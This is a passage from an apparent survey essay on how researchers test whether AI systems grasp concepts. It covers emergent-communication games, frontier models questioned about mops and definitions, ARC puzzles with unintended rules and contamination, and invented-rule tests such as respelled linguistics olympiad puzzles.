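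In *How agents see things*, Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018) rebuilt both games with 463 kinds of thing and 100 symbols. The agents received each picture as 4,096 numbers from an image-recognition network already trained to sort photographs into categories. After training the agents, Bouchacourt and Baroni replaced the pictures with random noise. Agents from the easier game still succeeded 95% of the time and agents from the harder game 87%, compared with 50% for guessing.

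The agents probably did this by using symbols to mark how the target differed from the other item, as "the brighter one" would, rather than what the target was. When the experimenters swapped the target and the other item in a pair of noise inputs, the sender's preferred symbol changed in over 99% of cases. The agents' internal representations also matched each other almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.98 in the easier game) but matched the input only loosely (0.33). For example, the sender's representations of two avocado pictures were dissimilar even though the inputs were similar, while its representations of a cabin and a telephone were nearly identical.

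For the harder game, Bouchacourt and Baroni go too far in inferring that the agents had extracted no concept-level information. Agents trained on it succeeded 83% of the time with pictures they did not share, so they must have used something that pictures of the same kind have in common, which could have been the beaver or the water around it.

Ben Zion, Carmeli and colleagues (2024), in *Semantics and Spatiality of Emergent Communication*, proved that meaningless messages can be an optimal solution to a referential game. Suppose every picture is assigned one of 100 symbols at random, and the receiver memorises the assignments. When it must choose between two pictures, it can fail only if both have the same symbol. This happens 1% of the time, and the receiver still guesses right in half of those cases, so it succeeds 99.5% of the time overall. No network can memorise pictures it has never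 seen, but any fixed calculation that spreads inputs evenly over the symbols would achieve the same result, and it could work on noise as well.

Ben Zion and colleagues propose a minimum requirement for a meaningful code, which they call semantic consistency. Two inputs with the same message should on average be more alike than two inputs picked at random:

E[ ‖x₁ − x₂‖² | S(x₁) = S(x₂) ] < E[ ‖x₁ − x₂‖² ]

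In a reconstruction game scored by squared distance, the receiver's best response to a message is the average of all the inputs that share it. The remaining error is the spread of those inputs around their average, so the best sender gives similar inputs the same message. Ben Zion and colleagues prove that every optimal code in such a game is semantically consistent if nothing restricts the receiver. Semantic consistency is a modest requirement, because inputs count as similar when the numbers that describe them, such as pixel values, are close. Two pictures can be close in that sense without showing the same kind of thing.

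Kouwenhoven (2025), in *Collaborative meaning-making*, found the same drift away from the input with three pretrained networks other than the 2018 image network. Adding a term to the training objective that rewarded agents for staying close to the input could prevent the drift, with virtually no effect on how well they communicated. A success rate therefore doesn't measure whether the agents' representations still resemble what they were shown.

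### Codes that generalise without being systematic

In *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages*, Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2020) trained two networks from scratch to play a reconstruction game. Each object had two to four attributes, each with 4 to 100 possible values. The agents received each object as a list with a separate slot for every attribute, so they never had to discover that colour and shape are different properties.

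Chaabouni and colleagues held out a tenth of the combinations. The agents got none of the held-out objects right when the two attributes had ten values each, but almost all of them right when each had 100. More training examples can't fully explain the improvement. When the experimenters drew 10,000 objects each time from larger and larger worlds, so that each value appeared alongside a smaller share of the others, accuracy on new combinations fell from 92.7% to 66.7% and then to 22.8%. A failure in a tiny world is therefore weak evidence that networks can't learn to combine concepts, and real agents would probably fail in the nine-object world above.

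Chaabouni and colleagues found a significant correlation between accuracy on new combinations and any of their three measures of compositionality in only 4 of 141 settings. This surprised the field because many researchers had assumed that agents need a compositional code, one that builds messages from parts with their own meanings, to describe new combinations. In one typical setting, the codes with over 98% accuracy had scores from 0.11 to 0.64 on topographic similarity, one of the three measures.

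They examined one successful code with three-symbol messages by scrambling some of the symbols before the receiver saw them. The receiver could identify the first attribute 89% of the time from the third symbol alone, and the second attribute 68% of the time from the second symbol alone. The first symbol alone gave the receiver almost no information, but adding it to either of the others raised accuracy on the attribute matching that other symbol to 100%. The first symbol therefore resolved the ambiguous cases, as context does for a word like "bank".

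A low topographic similarity does not show that the agents have failed to separate the attributes, partly because even a code that separates them fully can score below 1. Chaabouni and colleagues constructed a code in which each position encoded only one attribute, and it scored only 0.82 because one attribute took up two positions. Good generalisation also does not show that the agents have separate symbols for red and circle.

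Compositional codes did have one clear advantage, which was that new receivers learned them faster. When the experimenters froze a sender and trained new receivers from scratch, topographic similarity had a correlation of 0.87 with learning speed for receivers of the original design. This fits older research on how languages pass from one generation to the next. *From Signals to Structure* (2026) summarises that research as showing that compositional structure needs two pressures, one to tell meanings apart and one to keep the language easy to learn. A compositional code may therefore be better evidence of how the agents had to pass it on than of which concepts they have.

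### A game that rewards counting

*Math Takes Two* (Cooper and Cooper, 2026) is a benchmark designed around one concept, number. A speaker sees a picture of simple shapes, alone or in rows, columns and grids, and sends up to eight characters from an alphabet of eight. A listener then picks the matching picture from four. The agents first explore a limited set of shapes and quantities. They then go once through 100 practice examples with feedback, which introduce new shapes and larger quantities, and through 100 test examples without feedback, which introduce still more. With so few characters available, agents that can build a numeral for six from the parts they used for smaller numbers have an advantage over agents that need a new name for every quantity.

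The design is clean about prior exposure, because the rules exclude models trained on human language or mathematics and models with built-in mathematical abilities. The networks that Cooper and Cooper tested are not quite two agents, though. They train an encoder that turns a picture into eight symbols together with a decoder that rebuilds the picture from them, and another network then compares the rebuilt picture with the four candidates. For comparison, ten pairs of people played a shorter version. The test results were:

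| Test questions | Human pairs | Best network overall |
|---|---|---|
| All | 87% | 72% |
| With a new quantity | 73% | 69% |
| With a new shape | 84% | 56% |
| With both | 69% | 38.5% |

Guessing would give 25%. On this number benchmark, the network came close to the human pairs on new quantities but fell far behind on new shapes. It may have learned something about quantity that extends to larger numbers. A simpler explanation is that it can often pick the right one of four candidates from a blurred copy of the picture, with about the right amount of ink in about the right places. Cooper and Cooper acknowledge that matching pixels might work, as might picking the candidate that looks unfamiliar. They don't test whether the messages for five and six are related, which would be more direct evidence of a number system.

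The human result shows that people who have the concept of number can build a code for it under these constraints, but not that communication produces the concept. The participants already knew how to count, and each pair included someone with a technical background. One pair worked out the base-three numerals that the designers had used to generate the pictures.

A failure would not show that a pair lacks the concept either, because agreeing on an arbitrary signal is hard in itself. In *Quantifying the Emergence of Symbolic Communication*, by Cheng, Kuo and colleagues, thirteen pairs of people had to explain tasks such as "touch all the small objects" using only the movements of a car on a screen. Both partners understood "small" and "all", but the partners learning the tasks came to understand only 28% of the arbitrary signs that players introduced, compared with 81% of the signs that resembled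 their meaning. Networks have the same difficulty. In the harder photograph game, 81 of Bouchacourt and Baroni's 100 training runs never reached successful communication.

### New words on top of ready-made perception

In *Lexical Consensus* (Vera, 2026), the experimenter supplies the words instead of having the agents invent them. The words come from Lewis Carroll ("slithy", "mimsy", "vorpal"). The agents don't start untrained either, because they see photographs through DINOv2, a pretrained image network whose weights stay fixed. For each word, the basic learner averages DINOv2's descriptions of five example pictures, and it gives a new picture the word with the closest average. The design controls which words the agents know but not what DINOv2 learned beforehand.

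Vera varied what the words stood for. When each of three words named a single category, such as frogs, accuracy was 94%. It fell to 85% when each word covered two categories that DINOv2 represents similarly, to 65% for less similar pairs and to 53% for very different pairs. Vera describes this last figure as approaching chance, but guessing would give only 33%. A learner that stored the individual examples did no better, which suggests that the decline wasn't just due to an average being a poor summary of two distant groups of pictures.

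The decline might instead reflect similarity of meaning, since things of the same kind often look alike. Vera separated appearance from meaning using 100 pairs of categories, and measured closeness of meaning with WordNet, a database that arranges words by kind. Accuracy was 88% for pairs that looked alike but were unrelated in meaning, and 82% for pairs that were related in meaning but looked different. After he accounted for appearance, closeness of meaning predicted almost nothing about accuracy.

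A learner that can only attach words to groups of things that look alike will have trouble with abstract concepts such as "three", even if it learns "frog" well. Three frogs and three ships have little in common visually, but both are instances of "three".

Vera also had several agents, each with its own examples, settle on a shared use of words. When at least 70% of the agents agreed on a word for a new picture, the word was always right if they had received feedback on one another's choices, and right 98% of the time if they had not. The agents hardly needed to communicate because they all processed the pictures with the same pretrained network. When agents share a pretrained component, their agreement is weak evidence that they developed a shared use of words through the game.

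The problem is larger when the agents are pretrained language models, as in some recent signalling games. Kouwenhoven described objects to such models in English and numerals (for example, the colour "orange" and the amount 2) and had them produce made-up words for the objects. The words were new, but "orange" and "2" had appeared many times in the models' training data. Such an experiment can show how a naming convention develops among agents that already have the concepts, so it is closer to teaching a trained model invented words than to a clean-room design.

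### Translating between two invented languages

Another proposal is to test understanding by translation. Two languages, A and B, describe the same set of meanings, and their designers work independently. A system learns each language separately and never sees a message in A paired with its equivalent in B. If it can nevertheless translate, the argument goes, it must have passed through the meanings:

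translation(m) = M_B⁻¹( M_A(m) )

M_A maps a message in A to its meaning, and M_B⁻¹ maps that meaning to a message in B. With the two codes above, a system that receives "ba" in the systematic code should find the red circle and answer "gu" in the other code.

The strength of this argument depends on how the system learns the languages. If it learns them with pictures, the pictures provide the link. *Emergent Translation in Multi-Agent Communication* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2017) trained two agents with different native languages on a shared picture game, and the agents learned to translate without any parallel texts. Successful translation then shows that the system has connected both languages to the same pictures, but testing whether it can name pictures in each language would show much the same.

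A system that learns from text alone may only need to match statistical patterns. Suppose people mention red circles more often than anything else. The system could then pair the most common message in A with the most common message in B and be right without any idea of what either refers to. Levy, Paradise and colleagues (2025) report in *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication* that machine translation without parallel texts can translate codes that agents invented in referential games, which gives the objection practical weight. The translation was better when the agents' task involved more varied meanings.

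Making the statistics uninformative does not fix the test. Suppose there are two systematic codes for the nine objects, every object is mentioned equally often, and there is no other text. Nothing then distinguishes red from green, or colours from shapes. There are 3! × 3! × 2 = 72 structure-preserving ways to map one code onto the other, and only one is right, so even a person who understood colour and shape perfectly would have to guess. Translation is therefore possible only if the texts contain patterns that a system can match.

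Someone who thinks that using a concept in inference is a large part of grasping it may not regard matching patterns in richer texts as a cheat, since those patterns would include how statements follow from one another. But a system that has learned only how words relate to one another might still be unable to pick out a red circle. A better test would teach the system each language with pictures of some objects, then have it translate messages about combinations it had not seen in either language. This would not exclude every shortcut, but word frequencies alone would no longer be enough.

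### What a shared signal stands for

When untrained agents succeed on new objects, and the candidates do not give the answer away, the agents share a distinction that is useful for the task. Nobody gave them a word for it, which most tests of a language model cannot establish. But several distinctions can often solve the same task, and the reward does not favour the one humans use. In a counting game, a signal that always accompanies five shapes might stand for five, or for the area that five shapes usually cover. An experimenter can tell these apart by showing five tiny shapes and then two enormous ones, just as the noise test separated kinds of thing from differences between inputs.

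Even a signal that passes every such test would fall short of the human concept of five, because people also know that five is one more than four, and that two things and three things make five. The agents have no reason to learn this in a game where the receiver only has to choose the right picture. To test whether they have learned it, the experimenter would need a second task in which they use the same signals to add or compare quantities, without further training on what the signals mean.

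## What can a frontier model questioned in natural language show?

When researchers question a frontier model in ordinary language, they test the system that people use, so they don't have to extrapolate from a small network to a large one. The model also has a very wide range of concepts. Researchers can ask it whether a promise made under threat is still a promise, whereas Othello-GPT can only produce moves. They can also ask the model to define a concept, apply it to new cases, explain its answers and revise them after an objection.

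The drawback is that a model may answer correctly for some reason other than grasping the concept, or incorrectly because of how the researcher asked the question.

### Mops, pencils and whistles

In *Testing Causal Models of Word Meaning in LLMs*, Musker and Pavlick (2024) gave GPT-3, GPT-4 and the open model Falcon-40B the materials from a 2004 psychology experiment. All three models are now obsolete, but the design shows how much researchers can learn from a well-planned set of questions.

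The experiment tests the theory that people understand words such as "mop", "pencil" and "whistle" through a small causal model of each object. In this model, the object's structure and the user's action directly determine what happens. The maker's purpose and the user's goal also matter, but mainly through their effects on the structure and the action. Once a story fully describes the structure and the action, the purpose and the goal should make little difference.

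In the basic story, Jane ties thick cloth to a long stick to make something for wiping up water, and John later presses the cloth against a spill. Each other version spoils one factor, for example by replacing the cloth with plastic bags. Participants then rate from 1 to 7 whether John probably wiped up the water, whether the story illustrates the function of a mop, and whether "mop" is an appropriate name for the object.

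GPT-4's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.92 with those of the human participants, compared with 0.74 for Falcon-40B and 0.67 for GPT-3. For both people and GPT-4, spoiling the structure or the action lowered the first rating by three to four points, while spoiling the history or the goal lowered it by less than one.

In the first experiment, Falcon-40B looked better than its correlation suggests, because it treated structure as more important than history, or action as more important than goal, in all 12 relevant comparisons. In a second experiment, people, GPT-4 and GPT-3 gave lower ratings when the story spoiled either the history or the goal, and lower still when it spoiled both, but Falcon-40B's ratings did not change significantly. A researcher who ran only the first experiment would probably have concluded that Falcon-40B had the causal model.

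GPT-4 passed both experiments, but the results don't show why. It may have a causal model of mops, its training data may have included the 2004 materials, or it may have learned how people talk about mops without being able to work out what a mop would do.

### Talking about a concept and using it

Imitation is a particular problem for language models because their training text is full of people defining and discussing concepts. The same problem makes a model's claim to be conscious hard to interpret. The usual check is to compare what a model says about a concept with how it uses it, as Mancoridis and colleagues did. GPT-4o, for example, correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, completed a poem with a word that did not rhyme, and then correctly answered that the word did not rhyme.

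The researchers took some care to prevent the models from recalling examples seen in training. They wrote some of the literary examples themselves and took others from poetry competitions held after the models' training data ended. Economics PhD students wrote the game theory examples. For psychological biases, behavioural scientists labelled 40 posts from a Reddit forum.

The high failure rates count against the models only if people who can define the concepts would do much better. Mancoridis and colleagues did not measure this, but looked through the failures and judged that people who understood the concepts would not make such mistakes. That judgment is convincing for rhymes but less so for psychological biases, since someone can define the sunk cost fallacy and still disagree with an expert about whether a Reddit post is an example of it.

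A second measure doesn't need expert labels. The model produces an example or a non-example of a concept, then judges in a separate conversation whether the text is an example. Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the share of contradictions, so that 0 means perfect consistency and 1 means consistency no better than chance. GPT-4o scored 0.64, so it contradicted itself in 32% of cases. By early 2025, this kind of failure had almost disappeared in two models trained to reason in steps, OpenAI's small o3-mini (0.03) and DeepSeek-R1 (0.04).

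A model can be consistent and still be wrong. DeepSeek-R1 hardly ever contradicted itself, but it failed 52% of the editing tasks for concepts it had defined correctly. It may have had a stable but mistaken idea of some concepts, or it may have understood them and had trouble with the editing.

A third procedure is automated. When a model answers an exam question correctly, it writes five related questions, answers them and grades its own answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, wrote a question about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers, correctly answered that they were third cousins, and then marked the answer wrong. The models also had to write slightly incorrect answers and grade those. Across all models, the grade differed from the expected one about 31% of the time.

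Mancoridis and colleagues call their result a lower bound on misunderstanding, because a lenient grader would hide some errors. But the procedure can also overestimate misunderstanding. A model that understands the concept might overlook a small planted error, or plant an "error" that is correct. o3-mini's grades were wrong 33% of the time on this test, although it contradicted itself in under 2% of cases on the previous measure. The automated procedure probably measures both understanding and skill at marking answers.

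Another check is to alter a familiar definition slightly and ask the model whether it is still right. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) reports 69 falsified definitions that every tested model accepted. Both reasoning models accepted a further 78 that at least one other model rejected. Sometimes a reasoning model's working mentioned a possible problem with the definition, but the model accepted it anyway. This could happen if the model relies on the usual definition and doesn't check the altered one closely enough. However, one alteration only removed the words "in a primary element" from a definition of a standby component that takes over after a failure. Many engineers might accept that version too, because they would fill in the missing words.

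### Right answers from the wrong rule

Shortcuts are easier to see in puzzles, where a researcher can ask for both the answer and the rule behind it. Each puzzle in the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which François Chollet introduced in 2019, shows a few coloured grids before and after some change. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. ConceptARC, a simpler set from 2023, has ten puzzles for each of 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "same and different". Each puzzle has three test grids, for a total of 480 tests.

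*Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (Mitchell, Palmarini and Moskvichev, 2023) reported a large gap between GPT-4 and people on these puzzles. Two years later, OpenAI's o3 had closed the gap, at least when it received the grids as text. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) examined whether o3 and two other reasoning models were using the intended concepts. They asked each model to state its rule along with its answer, and classified the rules by hand.

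In the text version, each digit from 0 to 9 stands for an arbitrarily assigned colour. One puzzle asks for the colour in the middle. Claude Sonnet 4's rule was to find the least frequent values, sort them and return the second smallest. This would give the right answer for a row coded 3, 5, 8, but for 5, 3, 8 it would still return 5, although the middle colour is 3. Beger and colleagues call such a rule correct but unintended, because it fits all the examples without using the concept "middle".

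The results for models that received text and could run Python code were:

| Solver | Correct grids | Share of these with an unintended or incorrect rule |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 76% | 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55% | 19% |
| People (shown images) | 73% | 9% |

The human figure in the last column leaves out the 19% of rules that were missing or too unclear to classify. People also saw colours rather than digits, and they too might have used numerical patterns if they had seen digits. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested this. The comparison still shows that a correct grid is weaker evidence of the intended concept when it comes from one of these models than when it comes from a person, but it doesn't show that people are less inclined to take shortcuts in general.

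A model's stated rule also may not describe how it found its answer. The grids matched the stated rules in over 90% of the cases that Beger and colleagues examined, which makes the rules informative, but a model could produce a rule and a matching grid without using the rule to make the grid. The rules were also inconsistent. When each model took 48 of the tests three times, its rule fell into the same class all three times in only 54% to 56% of cases. Beger and colleagues did not examine the rules of newer models, so we can't tell from those models' higher scores whether unintended rules have become rarer.

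Using more test grids per puzzle provides a check that does not rely on the model's self-reports. For *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) wrote a program that generates new puzzles for the same 16 concepts, and used ten test grids for each puzzle. The best of the eight reasoning models they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, solved at least one grid in 93% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23%. Most of the puzzles were solvable, since at least one model solved all ten grids in 69% of them. The gap between 93% and 23% would arise if the model used a shortcut that works on only some grids, or if it had the right rule but made slips, since a single wrong cell makes the whole grid wrong.

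Many rules can also fit a few examples. Mondorf and colleagues trained a small network from scratch on the new puzzles. It solved all ten test grids in 2% of the puzzles with three examples per puzzle, and in 58% with 24 examples.

*PotARCin* (2026), a benchmark by Beger, Yi and Mitchell, tests five uses of each ARC rule instead of one, including writing the rule as an executable program. A system that can only transform grids would fail some of these tests. But a model that succeeds 90% of the time on each of five independent tests will pass all five only 59% of the time (0.9⁵), even if it understands every rule equally well. The benchmark therefore includes a comparison meant to separate this effect from real inconsistency.

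Researchers can also examine the activations of open-weight models, which anyone can download. Mondorf and colleagues tested whether related puzzles produced similar activations in Qwen3.5-27B. In one of the middle layers, a puzzle's activations were closer to those of a puzzle with the same operation, such as recolouring or moving an object, than to those of a puzzle with a different operation 73% of the time (chance is 50%). For puzzles that shared one of the 16 concepts, the figure was 64.5%. So the model organised the puzzles more by what to do to the objects than by the concepts the puzzles were meant to test. Mondorf and colleagues did not intervene on the activations, and they note that the model may not rely on this organisation to solve the puzzles.

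### Contamination and practice

ConceptARC has been public since 2023, so its puzzles may be in recent models' training data. The usual check is to write new puzzles. Mondorf and colleagues tested eight models, which averaged 54% on the original puzzles and 31% on the new ones. Contamination could explain the drop, but the new puzzles may also be harder.

In the original "count" puzzles, the answer is usually a simple bar whose length gives the number. In the new ones, the solver has to draw coloured stripes over the input grid. "Count" was Gemini 2.5 Pro's best concept on the original puzzles, at 87%, and Qwen3.5-27B's worst on the new ones, at 33%. This comparison is only suggestive because the models differ, but Mondorf and colleagues also suspect that the answer format made the new puzzles harder. Testing people on both sets would help, because a similar drop in their scores would make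 contamination a less likely explanation.

New test items rule out recall of those exact items, but not practice on similar ones. During post-training, a developer may reward a model for solving thousands of grid puzzles. This practice may teach the model concepts, as exercises teach students, but the skill may not carry over to puzzles presented in a different form.

Beger and colleagues replaced the ten digits in ARC puzzles with symbols such as "!" and "?". The puzzles were otherwise unchanged, but the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on the original ARC fell from 77% and 81% in two runs to 63% and 67%. On the harder second version of ARC, it fell from about 23% in both runs to 17% and 13%. Beger and colleagues conclude that training on ARC had fitted the model too closely to the digits.

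Another possible explanation is that a row of punctuation marks splits into tokens less regularly than a row of digits, which would make the grid harder to read even for a model that had never practised ARC. A researcher could measure this effect by giving the model a task unrelated to ARC, such as copying a grid, in both formats. Either way, the model kept most of its accuracy on the original ARC after the change, so dependence on the digits can't explain all of its success.

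Comparing a model before and after post-training would be more direct. Only the developer can do this for most frontier models, and the comparison would still not account for any grid puzzles in the pretraining text.

### When the question causes the failure

Experiments can make animals seem more or less capable than they are. An essay in the magazine Asterisk recalls Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof but was actually reading the questioner's face and body. When gibbons ignored tools placed on the ground, researchers concluded that gibbons could not use tools. But gibbons' hands are suited to swinging from branches, not to picking things up from flat surfaces, and the gibbons readily used the tools when researchers hung them from a branch.

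A model can fail a test because it lacks the knowledge being tested, or because it can't interpret the task or carry it out. Developmental psychologists call the difficulties of interpreting and carrying out a task "task demands", and Hu and Frank (2024) apply the idea to AI in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*.

The wording and layout of a prompt can greatly change a model's results. Musker and Pavlick tried six ways of presenting the household objects to GPT-3. Its correlation with people was 0.81 in the best version, which asked for yes-or-no answers and otherwise followed the human experiment most closely, and between 0.28 and 0.5 in the other five. Someone who had tried only one of those five would have rated GPT-3 much lower. But a researcher who tries enough versions and keeps the best may find one that matches people by luck. Musker and Pavlick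 therefore counted the five weaker results against GPT-3. For GPT-4 they used only the version closest to the original experiment.

Reporting every version prevents this kind of selection, but it doesn't show which version measures the concept best. A model that grasps a concept should still be able to apply it when the wording changes. If a model fails after the change, the researcher has to find out whether the new wording removed a helpful cue or added a difficulty.

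When Beger and colleagues showed o3 the ConceptARC puzzles as images instead of text, its accuracy without Python fell from 77% to 6%. With Python, which it could use to process the images, it reached 29%. The models often got the size of the grid wrong, an error unrelated to concepts such as "inside" or "middle". With images, they stated the intended rule more often than they produced the correct grid. When Python was available, o3 stated the intended rule in 40% of the image tests, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 23.5%, although only 6% of its grids were correct. Compared with grid accuracy alone, taking the stated rules into account lowered the estimate of the models' grasp of the concepts for text and raised it for images.

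### A model that changes between tests

A developer can change a chat model without announcing it. If a failure then disappears, outsiders may not know whether the new version grasps the concept better, has trained on the published test, or receives different hidden instructions. Frank (2023), a Stanford psychologist, pointed out in a Twitter thread that results from chat models are not reproducible if researchers can't keep the version and random seed fixed.

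Researchers can reduce the problem by naming the exact version, recording the date and repeating the test. Repetition matters because answers vary even when the model stays the same. When Beger and colleagues ran their tests three times, Claude Sonnet 4 was right every time or wrong every time on only 52% of them, and o3 on 81%. A single changed answer is therefore poor evidence that the developer has changed the model.

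A developer may still withdraw the model version a study used. Mondorf and colleagues avoided this by testing only open-weight models, which anyone can keep and test again. But such models often perform worse than the best closed ones, and their training data may still be undisclosed.

### Do tests designed for people suit machines?

Infants can't explain their answers, so developmental psychologists have long inferred what children understand from how they behave. In *Baby steps in evaluating the capacities of large language models*, Frank (2023) argues that these methods, used alongside the usual computational ones, can help researchers identify which abstractions underlie a language model's behaviour.

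One of these methods is to use materials the child can't have met before. For the household-object study, this would mean new objects and stories instead of those from 2004. Some researchers go further and invent the words and rules as well.

Another approach is to add a control condition that distinguishes a grasp of the concept from simple word association. For the mop, a control story might mention thick cloth, a stick and a spill but have John leave the cloth in a drawer. A model that only associates these words with mopping would still answer that he probably wiped up the water.

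These controls exclude only the explanations that the researcher has thought of, and a researcher who is used to children will mostly think of children's mistakes. Mancoridis and colleagues put the objection formally. Let f* be the correct interpretation of a concept, meaning the function that marks every possible use of it as valid or invalid. Let F_h be the set of interpretations that people might have, right or wrong, and F_l the set that language models might have. A set of questions S is a keystone, which only a person who understands the concept can answer without a mistake, if

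f ∈ F_h and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S ⇒ f = f*

Mancoridis and colleagues show that a keystone is also a valid test for language models if F_l = F_h.

That condition is sufficient but stricter than necessary. The test can still work if models misunderstand a concept in ways no person would, as long as each misunderstanding leads to a wrong answer somewhere in S. Researchers can therefore adapt a human test by collecting the mistakes models make and adding questions that expose them. Adding more questions of the same kind may not be enough. When Mancoridis and colleagues required correct answers to several classification questions as well as a correct definition, the models did only modestly better on ten further questions.

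A surprising success can also cast doubt on the test. Psychologists generally assumed that people pass the household-object test because their concepts are grounded in the physical world and in people's goals. Musker and Pavlick reason that if a model trained on text, or on text and images, lacks this grounding and still passes, the test does not detect grounding, even in people. The argument depends on knowing beforehand that the model lacks grounding. Someone who doubts this could take the same result as a sign that an AI system can learn a causal model of a mop from text alone.

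Human standards can also lead researchers to underestimate a system. Asterisk notes that birds' intelligence surprised scientists because birds have no neocortex, the brain region that supports much of human thought. Other parts of a bird's brain do similar work. A language model might likewise reach a correct rule in a way no person would, and a researcher who compares it only with people could mistake the difference for a failure.

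How much this matters depends on the concept. "Inverse" has an exact definition, so a researcher can check a model's answers against the mathematics without asking how people would answer. "Mop" has no such independent standard, because its meaning depends on how people use the word. Grasping the concept therefore partly means agreeing with people, which makes it especially hard to distinguish from imitating them.

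## What changes when a frontier model is tested on invented words and rules?

A model may answer well about mops because it has read how people talk about mops. Nobody has written about an action called "morving", so a researcher can make imitation harder by asking about that instead. An invented-rule test gives an already trained model new words, symbols or rules and asks it to use them. The model's training stays as broad and as poorly documented as before, but the researcher controls the test material. How much this helps depends on what the researcher invents:

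| Invention | Example | Prior exposure it removes | Prior exposure that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| New names for familiar things | Respell the words in a Welsh puzzle | What the model has read about those words | The kinds of grammar rule that the puzzle uses |
| A change to a familiar rule | Add numbers in base nine | Memorised answers, which are now wrong | The method, which needs only a small change |
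| A new system | Make up a language with its own endings and word order | This combination of rules | Each ingredient, such as the past tense |

Changing a familiar rule makes some errors easy to interpret. In base ten, 27 + 62 = 89. In base nine, the answer is 100, because a column carries when it reaches nine. A model that answers 89 has probably used the base-ten rule.

Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues popularised such tests in *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), calling them "counterfactual tasks". They altered 11 familiar tasks, for example by numbering the items in a Python list from one instead of zero, or by swapping the knights and bishops in chess. GPT-4 and other models of the time often did better than chance on the altered tasks, but clearly worse than on the originals. Part of the original score therefore depended on the usual conditions. The drop doesn't show that the models lacked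 the concepts, since people who understand addition also make mistakes in base nine.

### An invented word for "undo"

Suppose a researcher teaches a model three invented verbs. To "blick" a word is to move its first letter to the end, to "frup" a word is to swap its first two letters, and to "morv" a series of actions is to do whatever brings the original word back. Blicking STONE gives TONES, and frupping TONES gives OTNES. The researcher then asks the model to morv both actions, starting from OTNES.

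As with the cipher, the model has to undo the last action first. Undoing the frup gives TONES, and then undoing the blick gives STONE. The researcher can also add an action that deletes the first letter. Nothing can morv this action reliably, because STONE and ATONE both become TONE. A model that points this out has drawn a conclusion about "morv" that the instructions did not state.

The model has probably not seen "morv" used with this meaning, but it can read the word as "undo" and then use what it has learned about inverses from mathematics and programming texts. Giving examples instead of a definition would not prevent this, because a model that already has the concept can recognise it in the examples, as a person would. The test can therefore show that the model applies the concept of an inverse to new material, but not where the model got the concept.

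### Olympiad puzzles in altered spelling

Linguistics olympiads give school students puzzles about languages they don't know. Each puzzle contains words or sentences with their translations, and the students work out the language's rules and use them to translate new words or sentences. *UNVEILING* (2025) describes these puzzles as a test with minimal contamination, especially when the languages have very little written material. But some puzzles use Welsh or Italian, and a model that can already translate Welsh doesn't need to work out its rules.

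In *LingOly-TOO*, Khouja, Yang and colleagues (2025) respelled 82 puzzles from the UK Linguistics Olympiad. They had to preserve every pattern a solver needs. In Turkish, for example, the ending that means "without" depends on the word's last vowel. It is "-siz" if that vowel is e or i and "-suz" if it is o or u, and two other pairs of vowels have their own endings.

In Turkish, "ev" means "house" and "evsiz" means "homeless". A respelling can swap the pair e and i with the pair o and u, which turns "evsiz" into "ovsuz" and preserves the rule that pairs these vowels. Swapping only e and o would break up the pairs and could make the puzzle unsolvable. Khouja and colleagues therefore wrote separate respelling rules for each puzzle. They also removed the names of the languages and created up to six altered versions of each puzzle. They counted an answer as correct only if it exactly matched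 the expected answer.

The best score was about 59% with the original spelling and 48% with the altered spelling, the latter from GPT-5, which newer models have since replaced. GPT-5's score fell to 29% when Khouja and colleagues counted only the version of each question it did worst on. Occasional slips would also lower this figure, even for a model that grasped the rules.

Memorised answers are unlikely to explain the whole drop. Khouja and colleagues found a comparable drop when they tested some of the models on five puzzles from the 2025 competition that were not yet online. The models could not have been trained on the answers, though they might have been trained on text in the puzzles' languages.

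Such knowledge can be enough to answer some questions. When Khouja and colleagues removed the information needed to solve the puzzles, GPT-4o still got 8% right with the original spelling, compared with 2% with the altered spelling. For example, it correctly translated "A doctor went to Wales" into Welsh as "Aeth meddyg i Gymru". Respelling blocks this shortcut, but the shortcut may not account for the whole drop in scores.

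### Lost knowledge or harder reading?

Altered spelling might also make a puzzle harder for a solver who never knew the language. To check, Khouja and colleagues gave six of the easier puzzles to 172 people who spoke only English. The average score was 21.7% with the original spelling and 16.0% with the altered one. Only half the participants did better than guessing, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Unfamiliar-looking words may have discouraged people, who spent slightly less time on the altered puzzles.

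On the same six puzzles, the models' average drop was 12.8 points in one analysis and 8.6 in another. The drop for reasoning models was smaller, about the same as people's, so it gives little reason to think that they had relied on knowing the language of these puzzles. But Khouja and colleagues had mostly chosen languages that Google Translate does not cover. For one Japanese and one Finnish puzzle outside this group, the drop reached 59 points, and nobody measured how much harder people find those puzzles after respelling. *Think Fast* (2026), which uses the benchmark to compare models' abilities with the time people need for a task, assigns every altered version the same solving time as the original. The trial gives some reason to doubt that the altered versions are only as hard as the originals.

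Tokenisation is another possible cause. A tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, often keeps common words whole but breaks unusual strings into many small pieces. Tokenisation was also a possible cause when Beger and colleagues replaced the digits in ARC puzzles with punctuation marks.

Khouja and colleagues tested this explanation on one multilingual model, Aya-23-35B, by changing how its text was split:

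| Splitting method | Original spelling | Altered spelling | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual tokens | 8.7% | 5.0% | 3.7 points |
| Dash between letters | 5.1% | 4.5% | 0.6 points |
| One token per letter | 5.3% | 3.5% | 1.8 points |

They argue that tokenisation is not the main cause, because splitting the altered words differently did not improve the scores. But the table shows that the drop almost disappears when dashes separate the letters in both spellings. This could mean that the original spelling had benefited from its familiar tokens, but it could equally mean that splitting "meddyg" into six letters stops the model from recognising the Welsh word, just as respelling does. The scores with dashes are also so low that there was little room for a drop.

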